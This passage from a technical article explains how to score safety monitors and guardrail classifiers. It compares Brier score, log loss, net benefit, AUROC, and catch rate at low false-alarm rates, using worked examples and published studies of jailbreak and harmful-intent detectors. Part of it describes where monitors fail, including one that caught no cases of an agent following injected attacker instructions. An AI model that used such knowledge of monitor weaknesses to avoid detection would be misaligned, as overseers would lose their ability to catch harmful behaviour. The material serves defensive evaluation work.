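net benefit = catches ÷ n − (false alarms ÷ n) × c/(1 − c).

At c = 0.05, a false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a catch, so nineteen false alarms cancel one catch. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals π − R/(1 − c), where R is the cost at threshold c. Net benefit and R therefore rank classifiers identically at any one value of c.

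A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually next to two simple policies, flagging everything and flagging nothing. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of 0. Suppose the operator in the previous section's ten-item example thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so c is 0.25.

| Policy at c = 0.25 | Catches | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 3 | 4 | 0.167 |
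| Monitor B | 4 | 1 | 0.367 |
| Flag everything | 4 | 6 | 0.200 |

This operator would do better to flag all ten items than to use monitor A's scores as probabilities. Monitor B has almost twice the net benefit of flagging everything.

A decision curve doesn't produce a single number for ranking classifiers. If two curves cross within the range of thresholds an operator might use, the operator still has to decide how much weight to give each threshold.

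### Averaging over uncertain costs

Suppose a developer must choose a classifier before the operator chooses a value of c and sets the threshold there. The developer can calculate each test item's cost for every possible c and average those costs.

A benign item with score s causes a false alarm whenever c is at most s, and the false alarm costs c. With equal weight on every c between 0 and 1, the average cost is

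∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.

A harmful item with score s causes a miss whenever c is above s, and the miss costs 1 − c. The average cost is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

In both cases the result is half the squared difference between the score and the outcome, so the average over all items is half the Brier score.

If the developer instead gives each c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become

∫₀ˢ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − s) for a benign item, and

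∫ₛ¹ dc/c = −ln s for a harmful one.

This equals log loss exactly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes a numerical check of the same relation. In a simulated betting game, the weighted area between a forecast's cost curve and an ideal forecaster's matched the forecast's shortfall in the game to four decimal places.

Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of the costs at different thresholds, and every choice of non-negative weights gives a proper scoring rule. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each cost ratio. Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived the integral formula for this sum in 1966, and Schervish generalised it in 1989. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the weighted sum to the way a Fourier transform builds a function out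 of simple waves.

The Brier result appears on two scales. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two in their main text, where they equate the Brier score with the average cost, but the proof in their appendix gives twice the average cost. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) avoids the discrepancy by setting the cost of a false alarm at 2c and the cost of a miss at 2(1 − c). Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) use the same doubled costs in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* and plot their average against c, in what they call a Murphy curve. The height of the curve at c = 1/2 is the error rate, and the area under it is the Brier score. The factor of two never changes which classifier scores better, but it matters when reading a score as an actual cost.

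The two sets of weights differ most at extreme cost ratios. Equal weight on c puts half the total weight between 0.25 and 0.75, where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other. Cases where a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm get only about 8%. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the range from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. Its total weight is infinite, so a single harmful item with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss of a whole test set infinite. In a test set of n items, the same item adds at most 1/n to the Brier score. The economist Selten objected in 1998 that log loss treats such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". A later section describes a case in which selecting by log loss gave a bad result.

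### What separates the two monitors

Monitor A has a Brier score of 0.199 and a log loss of 0.613, while monitor B has a Brier score of 0.072 and a log loss of 0.251. The next table shows where the difference comes from. Its first four rows are sums over the items named.

| Items | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Log loss, A | Log loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth harmful item (both miss it) | 0.810 | 0.303 | 2.303 | 0.799 |
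| First benign item (both flag it) | 0.360 | 0.303 | 0.916 | 0.799 |
| Other three harmful items | 0.303 | 0.053 | 1.060 | 0.380 |
| Other five benign items | 0.515 | 0.065 | 1.851 | 0.536 |
| Mean over all ten items | 0.199 | 0.072 | 0.613 | 0.251 |

The fourth harmful item, which A scores at 0.10 and B at 0.45, accounts for about 40% of the gap under either rule. The shared false alarm contributes little, since A's score of 0.60 is only slightly worse than B's 0.55. The remaining 55% comes from the eight items that both monitors classify correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

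Monitor B is at least as good as A for every decision, as the informativeness gaps in the previous section showed. By Schervish's theorem, B therefore does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. The gap of 0.32 is the largest vertical distance between the two monitors' Murphy curves, and the difference in their Brier scores, about 0.127, is the average distance.

### Proper and strictly proper

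A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability p cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than p. It is strictly proper if stating anything else makes the expected score worse. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper because they put weight on every threshold. The error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it puts all its weight at c = 1/2 and so gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of that point for a given outcome.

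Suppose an item is harmful with a true probability of 0.7.

| Stated probability | Expected error rate | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.294 | 1.389 |

All three forecasts lead to the same verdict and the same expected error rate, but the honest forecast has the best Brier score and log loss. For the Brier score, the penalty for being off by ε is ε², as Hoessly (2026) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*.

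Some scoring rules are improper, meaning that a forecaster can get a better expected score by stating a false probability. One is mean absolute error, which penalizes a forecast by its distance from the outcome. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected penalty for stating q is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the forecaster states a probability of 1. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because other forecasts can match the expected score of the true probability but never beat it.

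The distinction has caused some confusion. Harrell's *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* calls accuracy improper in its title. The original post, *damage caused by classification* (2017), also used the word in the text. The current version correctly says that accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule, but it still uses "improper" elsewhere. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) cited Harrell's blog in *Properization* when they rejected "recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere", but they agreed with him that the error rate has serious limitations as a performance measure.

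Harrell's main example illustrates these limitations with 400 simulated people whose chance of an event depended strongly on both age and sex. A model with age alone had the highest accuracy, and adding sex lowered it, although a likelihood-based test showed that both variables mattered. Because accuracy is proper, adding sex could not have lowered it with the true probabilities and unlimited data. It did here because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the 0.5 threshold, so a few people near the threshold can outweigh real improvements for everyone else. Someone choosing a safety classifier using a few hundred labelled items faces the same risk.

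### Calibration and discrimination

A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are wrong or that the classifier can't tell harmful items from benign ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two by computing the score three times:

- S is the mean score of the classifier as it stands.
- S_C is the mean score after recalibration, which replaces the classifier's scores with observed frequencies but never reverses their order.
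- S_R is the mean score of a constant forecast equal to the prevalence.

Miscalibration is S − S_C, the amount that recalibration would save. Discrimination is S_R − S_C, the advantage of the recalibrated classifier over the constant forecast. The original score is then

S = miscalibration − discrimination + S_R.

The last term measures how hard the test set is and is the same for all classifiers. The split works for any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score on the ten-item example, the split gives these values.

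| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (S) | 0.199 | 0.072 |
| After recalibration (S_C) | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Constant forecast of 0.4 (S_R) | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Miscalibration | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| Discrimination | 0.107 | 0.190 |

About two-thirds of B's advantage comes from better discrimination and one-third from better calibration. These numbers only illustrate the method, because with just ten items the recalibrated scores fit the sample much too closely.

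Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the split to real forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, made a day ahead by four institutions.

| Forecast | Error rate | Brier score | Log loss | Miscalibration (Brier) | Discrimination (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.205 | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.263 | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.273 | 0.184 | infinite | 0.007 | 0.035 |
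| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

ASSA and MCSTAT have almost the same error rate, but ASSA is well calibrated and discriminates poorly, while MCSTAT discriminates better and is badly calibrated. Which is better depends on the error costs, with MCSTAT having the lower cost at thresholds up to about 0.30 and ASSA above 0.50. It also depends on the scoring rule. ASSA has the better Brier score, but its log loss is infinite because at least one forecast it made with certainty was wrong.

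The split helps someone choose between two such forecasts, because calibration is usually easier to repair than discrimination. Ideal recalibration would lower MCSTAT's Brier score to about 0.159 and ASSA's to about 0.176, so MCSTAT would overtake ASSA. Temperature scaling, a common repair, adjusts all scores with a single constant. It doesn't change the order of the items, so it cannot fix poor discrimination.

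A low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores from different populations. A perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 if every item has a 50% chance of being harmful, but 0 if every item is definitely harmful or definitely harmless, even if half the items in both populations are harmful. A guardrail may therefore appear better than a competitor's only because its test set was easier.

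### The objection from medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argued against using the Brier score to choose medical tests. They imagined cancer patients of whom 20% have tumour cells in nearby lymph nodes. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does comparatively little harm, so a surgeon could reasonably operate on anyone with at least a 5% risk. One test catches 95% of cases with a specificity of 50%, and the other catches 50% with a specificity of 95%. The surgeon should clearly choose the first, but the second has the better Brier score.

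| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at c = 0.05 | Average cost, c from 0.05 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0.175 |

Lower values are better, except for net benefit. By the Brier score, treating no one is far better than using the sensitive test. The score here counts a positive test as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0, so it equals the error rate. When Assel and colleagues instead used the actual probability of disease after each result, the two tests' Brier scores were much closer, but the specific test still had the better score, 0.117 compared with 0.139 for the sensitive test.

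F1 leads to the same mistake: it is 0.48 for the sensitive test and 0.59 for the specific one. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, reported this problem in a cancer detection scenario, where F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity even though missing a cancer could be fatal. Developers of guardrails against rare but serious harms have reason to take this result seriously, because F1 is the main metric in much of the guardrail literature.

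Assel and colleagues limited their claim to decisions about clinical use. They had used Brier scores themselves in the early stages of developing models, and acknowledged that they had not examined variants of the score that allow for unequal costs.

Hoessly discusses an example in which the problem appears with a single item, where the event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.100, and a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125. However, an operator with c = 0.05 would let the item pass on the first forecast, at an expected cost of 0.095, and flag it on the second, at an expected cost of 0.045. The forecast with the better Brier score therefore leads to more than twice the expected cost. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score, so it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts an operator should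 choose.

### Restricting the score to plausible costs

Flores and colleagues trace these results to the weights. The Brier score averages over every c from 0 to 1. The surgeon's c might be 0.05 or 0.20, but it would never be 0.9, which would treat an unnecessary operation as nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Their solution is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b.

The derivation is the same as before with different limits. Write clip(z) for z moved to the nearest value between a and b. With equal weight on every c in the range, the average cost is

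1/(2(b − a)) × mean of {[y − clip(s)]² − [y − clip(y)]²},

where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. The second square removes the error that clipping alone would give a perfect score. Flores and colleagues again omit the factor of two in their statement of the formula. If the logarithm of the cost ratio has equal weight instead, a benign item contributes ln[(1 − a)/(1 − clip(s))] and a harmful one ln[b/clip(s)]. Dividing the mean contribution by ln[b(1 − a)/(a(1 − b))] gives the average cost. Their printed version of this formula has the opposite sign.

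The last column of the surgeon's table uses the equal-weight formula for c between 0.05 and 0.20. It correctly ranks the sensitive test first. It also puts the specific test slightly ahead of treating everyone, the reverse of their order by net benefit at 5%, because treating everyone does worse as c approaches 0.20. Flores and colleagues obtained the same order for these four policies in a simulation of a million patients. Their results for the accompanying prediction models are less trustworthy. The well-calibrated model has a worse full Brier score than one that underestimates risk, although both rank patients equally well. That should not happen with a strictly proper rule and so many patients, and Assel and colleagues had found the opposite.

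If the operator of a safety monitor believes a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, c ranges from 1/101 (about 0.0099) to 1/11 (about 0.0909). We can add a monitor C to the ten-item example, identical to B except that it gives the fourth harmful item 0.02 instead of 0.45.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.199 | 0.072 | 0.138 |
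| Log loss | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.563 |
| Average cost, equal weight on c | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.106 |
| Average cost, equal weight on log cost ratio | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.084 |

C is better than A by both the Brier score and log loss, but its error cost within the operator's range is more than three times A's. All of A's scores are at least 0.10, above the top of the range, so this operator would flag all ten items, six of them false alarms, and A would be no better than flagging everything. C is worse than flagging everything because it misses the fourth harmful item whenever c is above 0.02, that is, when a miss is less than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. B comes first because it scores two benign items low enough to let them pass in part of the range without missing anything harmful.

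The last two rows differ because they weight the same range differently. Weighting all values of c equally puts half the weight on misses less than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting all values of the logarithm of the ratio equally moves that halfway point to about 32 times. Both weightings rank the monitors in the same order here, but an operator comparing closer candidates should check both.

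Restricted scores can also reverse a choice on real data. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, one of which they had tuned for a treatment threshold of 2%. The tuned model's full Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three, and its log loss was also worse. But it had the best Brier score when they restricted the thresholds to between 1.66% and 3%, a range that reflects disagreement among medical guidelines. It scored 0.000545, against 0.000662 for each of the others, and it remained the best when they moved the limits of the range moderately. This is not surprising, since they had designed the model for this range, but a developer using either full score would have rejected it.

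The idea has precedents. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes scoring rules whose weights can follow any distribution over thresholds, including one concentrated at a single point. Flores and colleagues favour a plain interval because experts can often say which cost ratios are unreasonable but rarely specify the shape of a distribution.

A restricted score is proper but not strictly proper. If the range of thresholds ends at 0.09, raising a harmful item's predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.95 doesn't change the score. The restriction is meant to ignore such changes, but this means the operator could miss differences that matter if the threshold later moves outside the range. The operator also has to trust the predicted probabilities near the thresholds in question, where test sets may contain very few items.

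### Which metric for which decision

Flores and colleagues summarize their argument in a guide with two questions. Does the operator decide about each item separately, or can only a fixed number K of items be flagged? And does the person choosing the classifier already know the threshold, or K?

| | Each item decided separately | Fixed number K of items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score or log loss, restricted to plausible costs where possible | AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve |
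| Threshold or K known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or catch rate among the top K |

They consider the top left cell the most common situation in practice, although few of the papers in their survey used its metrics. A guardrail that blocks or allows each request independently belongs in the left column, while a team that can review 200 logs a day belongs in the right. If the team reviews a fixed number K of logs and P logs are harmful, the cost is cK + (1 − c)P minus the number of harmful logs caught. Only that last number differs between monitors, so the team can choose the monitor that catches the most harmful logs without estimating c.

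The guide assumes that an operator who decides item by item will set the threshold equal to c. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show how much this assumption matters. They compared a naive Bayes model, which ranked items better, with a decision tree, which had the better Brier score. The figures are expected losses when all values of c are equally likely.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
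|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of items flagged follows c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model does worse than the decision tree under the first two methods, but it has the lowest loss of all under the third, which uses only the order of its scores. An operator who could set thresholds by the share of items flagged would therefore have missed the best option by choosing the decision tree for its better Brier score.

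Anthropic and Karne set the thresholds described earlier by limiting the false-alarm rate, a method that has no separate cell in the guide. When harmful items are very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so limiting the false-alarm rate is nearly the same as limiting the number of flags. The closest match is therefore the bottom right cell, and the figure to compare is the catch rate at the permitted false-alarm rate.

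## Ranking metrics and detection at low false-alarm rates

A classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The catch rate at a permitted false-alarm rate is one point on this curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

### Drawing the curve

The curve for monitor A in the ten-item example starts with the threshold above A's highest score, where A flags nothing and both rates are 0. The threshold then drops past one item at a time. Each of the four harmful items moves the curve up by 1/4, and each of the six benign items moves it right by 1/6. A's two highest scores belong to harmful items, so the curve first rises to 1/2. The benign item at 0.60 then moves it one step to the right, and the harmful item at 0.55 raises it to 3/4. The other five benign items move it to the right-hand edge, and the last harmful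 item, at 0.10, raises it to 1.

The area under this curve consists of six columns, one for each benign item. Each column's height is the share of harmful items that score above that benign item, so measuring the area amounts to counting the harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful item scores higher.

| Benign item | Harmful items above it, A | Harmful items above it, B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 2 | 3 |
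| Each of the other five | 3 | 4 |
| Total, out of 24 pairs | 17 | 23 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.96 |

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil pointed out that statisticians already called this share of correctly ordered pairs the Wilcoxon statistic.

### What AUROC leaves out

Unlike accuracy at 0.5, AUROC separates A from B, because it depends on the order of all ten items and not just on which side of one threshold they fall. But it depends only on that order. If a developer divides all of B's scores by ten, its AUROC stays at 0.96, although B now flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5 and its Brier score worsens from 0.072 to 0.341. An operator who uses the scores as probabilities would then have a much worse monitor.

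AUROC also doesn't show which part of the ROC curve improved. Raising the score of A's fourth harmful item from 0.10 to 0.17, as in the earlier example, increases AUROC to 0.75 but helps only an operator willing to flag five of the six benign items. Lowering the score of A's first benign item from 0.60 to 0.50 instead gives the same AUROC, but lets an operator who tolerates no false alarms catch three harmful items rather than two.

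AUROC can be misleading when two ROC curves cross, with one classifier better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. In *Evaluating diagnostic tests*, Hand calls this weakness well understood and argues that AUROC has a more fundamental one, which concerns the balance between false alarms and missed detections.

### Hand's objection

Like the Brier score, AUROC can be read as an average cost. For the Brier score, all values of c, the cost of a false alarm, are equally likely. For AUROC, c comes from the classifier's own scores: pick an item at random and use its score as c. If the classifier is calibrated and the operator sets the threshold equal to c, the average cost for a large set of items with prevalence π is

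2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

One half of this formula comes from false alarms and the other from misses. Because the classifier is calibrated, a fraction c of the items with score c are harmful. Averaging the false-alarm rate weighted by c therefore gives π times its average over the scores of harmful items. That average is the probability that a benign item outranks a harmful one, or 1 − AUROC. The same reasoning gives the half for misses.

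AUROC averages a monitor's losses over different views of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but the monitor's own scores determine how much weight each view gets. If most of the scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, AUROC mainly reflects losses to operators who consider the two errors about equally bad. If the scores lie near 0 and 1, it mainly reflects losses to operators who consider one error far worse than the other. Yet how bad a missed attack is doesn't depend on which monitor the operator is testing. In *Measuring Classifier Performance*, Hand (2009) therefore proposed an alternative, now called the H-measure, which uses the same fixed weights for all classifiers.

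*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the objection to cases where the verdict on an item depends only on its own score and the threshold, not on other items' scores. It therefore applies to a guardrail that decides on each request separately, but not to a team that reviews a fixed number of logs, since whether the team reads a given log depends on how suspicious the others are.

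Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built their defence of AUROC on this second type of decision. Suppose the operator chooses what share of items to flag, and flags more of them the worse a miss is, so that the share equals 1 − c. If all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss, on their scale of doubled costs, is

1/3 + π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUROC).

The classifier with the higher AUROC therefore always has the lower expected loss. In their comparison, the naive Bayes model had an AUROC of 0.79 and the decision tree had 0.67. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, the formula gives losses of 0.188 and 0.248, the same as those given earlier.

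*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) summarises the dispute as one about assumptions. Defenders of AUROC consider Hand's cost distribution unnatural and prefer a measure that doesn't require guessing one. But their own assumption, that flagging 90% of items deserves the same weight as flagging 1%, is also hard to accept for a monitor. A team that can read 200 logs out of a million will only ever flag 0.02%. If the team knows its capacity, it needs only one point on the curve, close to the left-hand edge.

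### Why monitors work at low false-alarm rates

For the table, suppose a service receives a million benign requests and 100 harmful ones a day. Suppose also that its monitor catches all 100 harmful requests at each false-alarm rate, which is optimistic, and that a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged request and works eight hours a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | Reviewers needed |
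|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 209 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 5 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers would read about 500 requests for each harmful one they found. If the monitor refused flagged requests instead of sending them to reviewers, it would turn away 50,000 innocent requests a day. Anthropic's choice of 0.1% for the second stage of its cascade therefore makes sense.

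AUROC contains little information about performance at false-alarm rates up to 1%, because they take up only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. A monitor that catches nothing at those rates and everything at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.99. In the service above, it would raise 10,000 false alarms before catching anything.

### Catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

A simple remedy is to report the catch rate at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. The evaluator chooses a permitted rate α, finds the lowest threshold at which the classifier flags no more than a share α of the benign test items, and reports the catch rate at that threshold. When α is 1%, papers often write the result as "TPR@1%FPR", for the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

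This practice has a precedent in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) criticized the use of average accuracy to compare these attacks, because it doesn't show whether an attack can confidently identify anyone in the training data. The paper recommended measuring the catch rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, while the paper's new attack was ten times as powerful at low false-alarm rates.

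Two attacks that try to identify a model's training records can have the same AUROC but perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. One hypothetical attack ranks 20% of the training records above every other record and orders the rest at random. In another, the scores of training and non-training records follow bell curves of equal width, with a slightly higher average for training records. Both can have an AUROC of 0.60, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the first identifies 20% of the training records and the second about 0.3%. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports a simple attack on an image classifier that had an AUROC of 0.61 but did hardly better than chance at low false-alarm rates.

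A 2025 post on an AI safety forum, by someone with a background in privacy research, urged developers of misalignment detectors to adopt the same standard and report catch rates at false-alarm rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The detectors that prompted the post had AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, so there was almost no room left on that metric to show that a later detector was better.

### Log-space AUROC

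A catch rate at one false-alarm rate depends on a single threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, considered this too noisy for comparing jailbreak detectors, and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-alarm rates. They used log-space AUROC, which averages the catch rate over a range of low false-alarm rates. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, define it as the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0.001 and 0.1, with that axis on a logarithmic scale and the result rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If C(f) is the catch rate at false-alarm rate f, then

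log-space AUROC = (1/2) × ∫ C(10ᵘ) du, for u from −3 to −1.

False-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% span two powers of ten, so the maximum area is 2, and dividing by 2 rescales it to 1. Rates from 0.1% to 1% count for half the score, and rates from 1% to 10% count for the other half. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful items throughout the lower range and 90% throughout the upper range scores 0.75. On a linear axis, the upper range would count for 91% of the score.

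The values are not comparable with ordinary AUROC values. Random guessing gives about 0.02 instead of 0.5, and the monitor that catches nothing up to a false-alarm rate of 1% gets 0.5 instead of 0.99.

The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the metric. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to require evidence from several parts of a conversation, so that a few alarming words alone would not trigger it. On conversations about biology, AUROC rose from 97.4% to 98.2%, while the catch rate at 1% false alarms improved by 35.55% and log-space AUROC by 16.80%.

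### High AUROC and low catch rates

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how far AUROC and the catch rate can diverge. He built detectors from the activations of 12 small language models from four families. Each family had a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version modified to stop refusing requests. He fitted each detector to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, then tested it on 670 harmful prompts and 750 benign ones, including 250 that only sound dangerous. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

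| How the detector scores a prompt | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of activations, weights tuned for ranking | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Weighted sum, weights from the difference between the average harmful and benign prompt | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle from a reference direction | 0.962 | 0.607 |

The gap in catch rate between the top two methods was 13 times their gap in AUROC. Catch rates differed even more between models. With the difference-of-averages method, the detector for the modified Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.961 and caught 53.0% of harmful prompts, while the one for the modified Llama 3.2 had an AUROC of 0.989 and caught 86.9%.

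In this example, AUROC ranked the two detectors correctly but understated the difference between them. On two of the 12 models, though, the method with the highest AUROC did not have the highest catch rate. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2, the angle method had an AUROC of 0.989 and a catch rate of 0.809, compared with 0.988 and 0.857 for the tuned weights. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so these reversals may be due to chance.

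Two further results are more convincing. ShieldGemma, a published safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30.4% of the harmful ones at 1% false alarms. Llorente-Saguer also tested the detector fitted to the base version of Gemma 3 on the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922 and its catch rate was 17.5%, compared with 0.979 and 75.1% for a detector fitted to the instruction-tuned version. A developer who checked only AUROC after updating a model might keep a detector that caught far fewer harmful prompts than a refitted one would.

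Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds as an operator would have to, on calibration data separate from the test data. In one of the four settings he studied, monitors had to recognise high-stakes inputs, with thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The best monitor, which combined the text with the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64.2% of high-stakes inputs. A monitor that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.940 and caught 37.8%. An AUROC gain of 0.017 therefore came with a 26-percentage-point increase in the share of high-stakes inputs caught (95% confidence interval 15 to 43).

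The best monitor would probably have caught more than 64.2% at a true 5% false-alarm rate, because its actual rate on the test data was only 0.66%. Gao wanted 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within the 5% budget, and with only 69 benign calibration items, he had to set the threshold at the highest benign score. The low catch rate therefore reflects a shortage of calibration data as well as the monitor's ranking.

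Another setting used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent reads text containing an attacker's instructions. The monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would follow those instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% budget, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. Comparing these two results exaggerates the contrast, because Gao computed that AUROC over single attempts, whereas each case consisted of ten attempts and counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. When he computed AUROCs over cases, the two main activation-based monitors scored only about 0.80.

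Gao also found a change that lowered AUROC but raised the catch rate. In a setting where monitors predicted refusals, he trained one for false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the catch rate at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. He had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. The two metrics can therefore move in opposite directions, but this example doesn't show that this kind of training generally helps.

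### Noise from a handful of benign items

Measuring a monitor's performance at low false-alarm rates requires many benign test items. With 1,000 of them, a rate of 0.1% permits one false alarm, so the threshold sits just above the second-highest benign score, and the reported catch rate depends on that single item. If a labeller mistakenly marked two very harmful items as benign, the threshold may be so high that the monitor seems to catch almost nothing.

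Chance also makes the threshold unreliable. If the test items are a random sample of benign traffic, the true false-alarm rate at this threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 999. Its average is 0.2%, twice the intended rate, and its central 95% runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%. For the service with a million benign requests, that is about 240 to 5,600 false alarms a day. With 100,000 benign test items, the range narrows to between about 0.08% and 0.12%.

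Llorente-Saguer's confidence intervals show the effect. He had 750 benign prompts, so seven or eight of them determined the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. For the tuned weights on the modified Qwen2.5, the AUROC was 0.981 (interval 0.975 to 0.986), while the catch rate was 0.718 (interval 0.455 to 0.840). If the threshold had been known exactly, 670 harmful prompts would have given a catch-rate interval of about 0.68 to 0.75. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the few benign prompts near the threshold.

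Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of benign items that can support a threshold. Suppose the operator puts the threshold at the highest of m benign scores. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is α, the chance that m independent benign items all stay at or below it is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the operator needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so

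m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − α).

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Benign items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and they don't ensure that the threshold will catch much. In one of Gao's settings, a test of web-browsing agents, only 23 independent benign items were available for calibration. He set no threshold and didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

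Log-space AUROC depends less on a single threshold, but it still needs enough benign items. Half of its range covers false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 1%, so with 1,000 benign items, that half depends on the ten or so that score highest. He et al. report log-space AUROC for one comparison with only 50 benign items. The lowest nonzero false-alarm rate there is 2%, so almost two-thirds of the metric's range depends on a single benign item.

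Averaging can also rank the wrong monitor first for a particular operator. Suppose one monitor catches 40% of harmful items at false-alarm rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates, while another catches 65% at every rate. The first has the higher log-space AUROC, 0.70 against 0.65, but an operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% should choose the second.

### Test items and real traffic

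A catch rate at 1% false alarms also depends on which benign items the evaluator uses. He et al. tested one probe on the same harmful chemistry conversations with different sets of benign text. Its log-space AUROC was 0.999 when the benign items were science exam questions and 0.680 when they were harmless chemistry questions that people had asked a chatbot.

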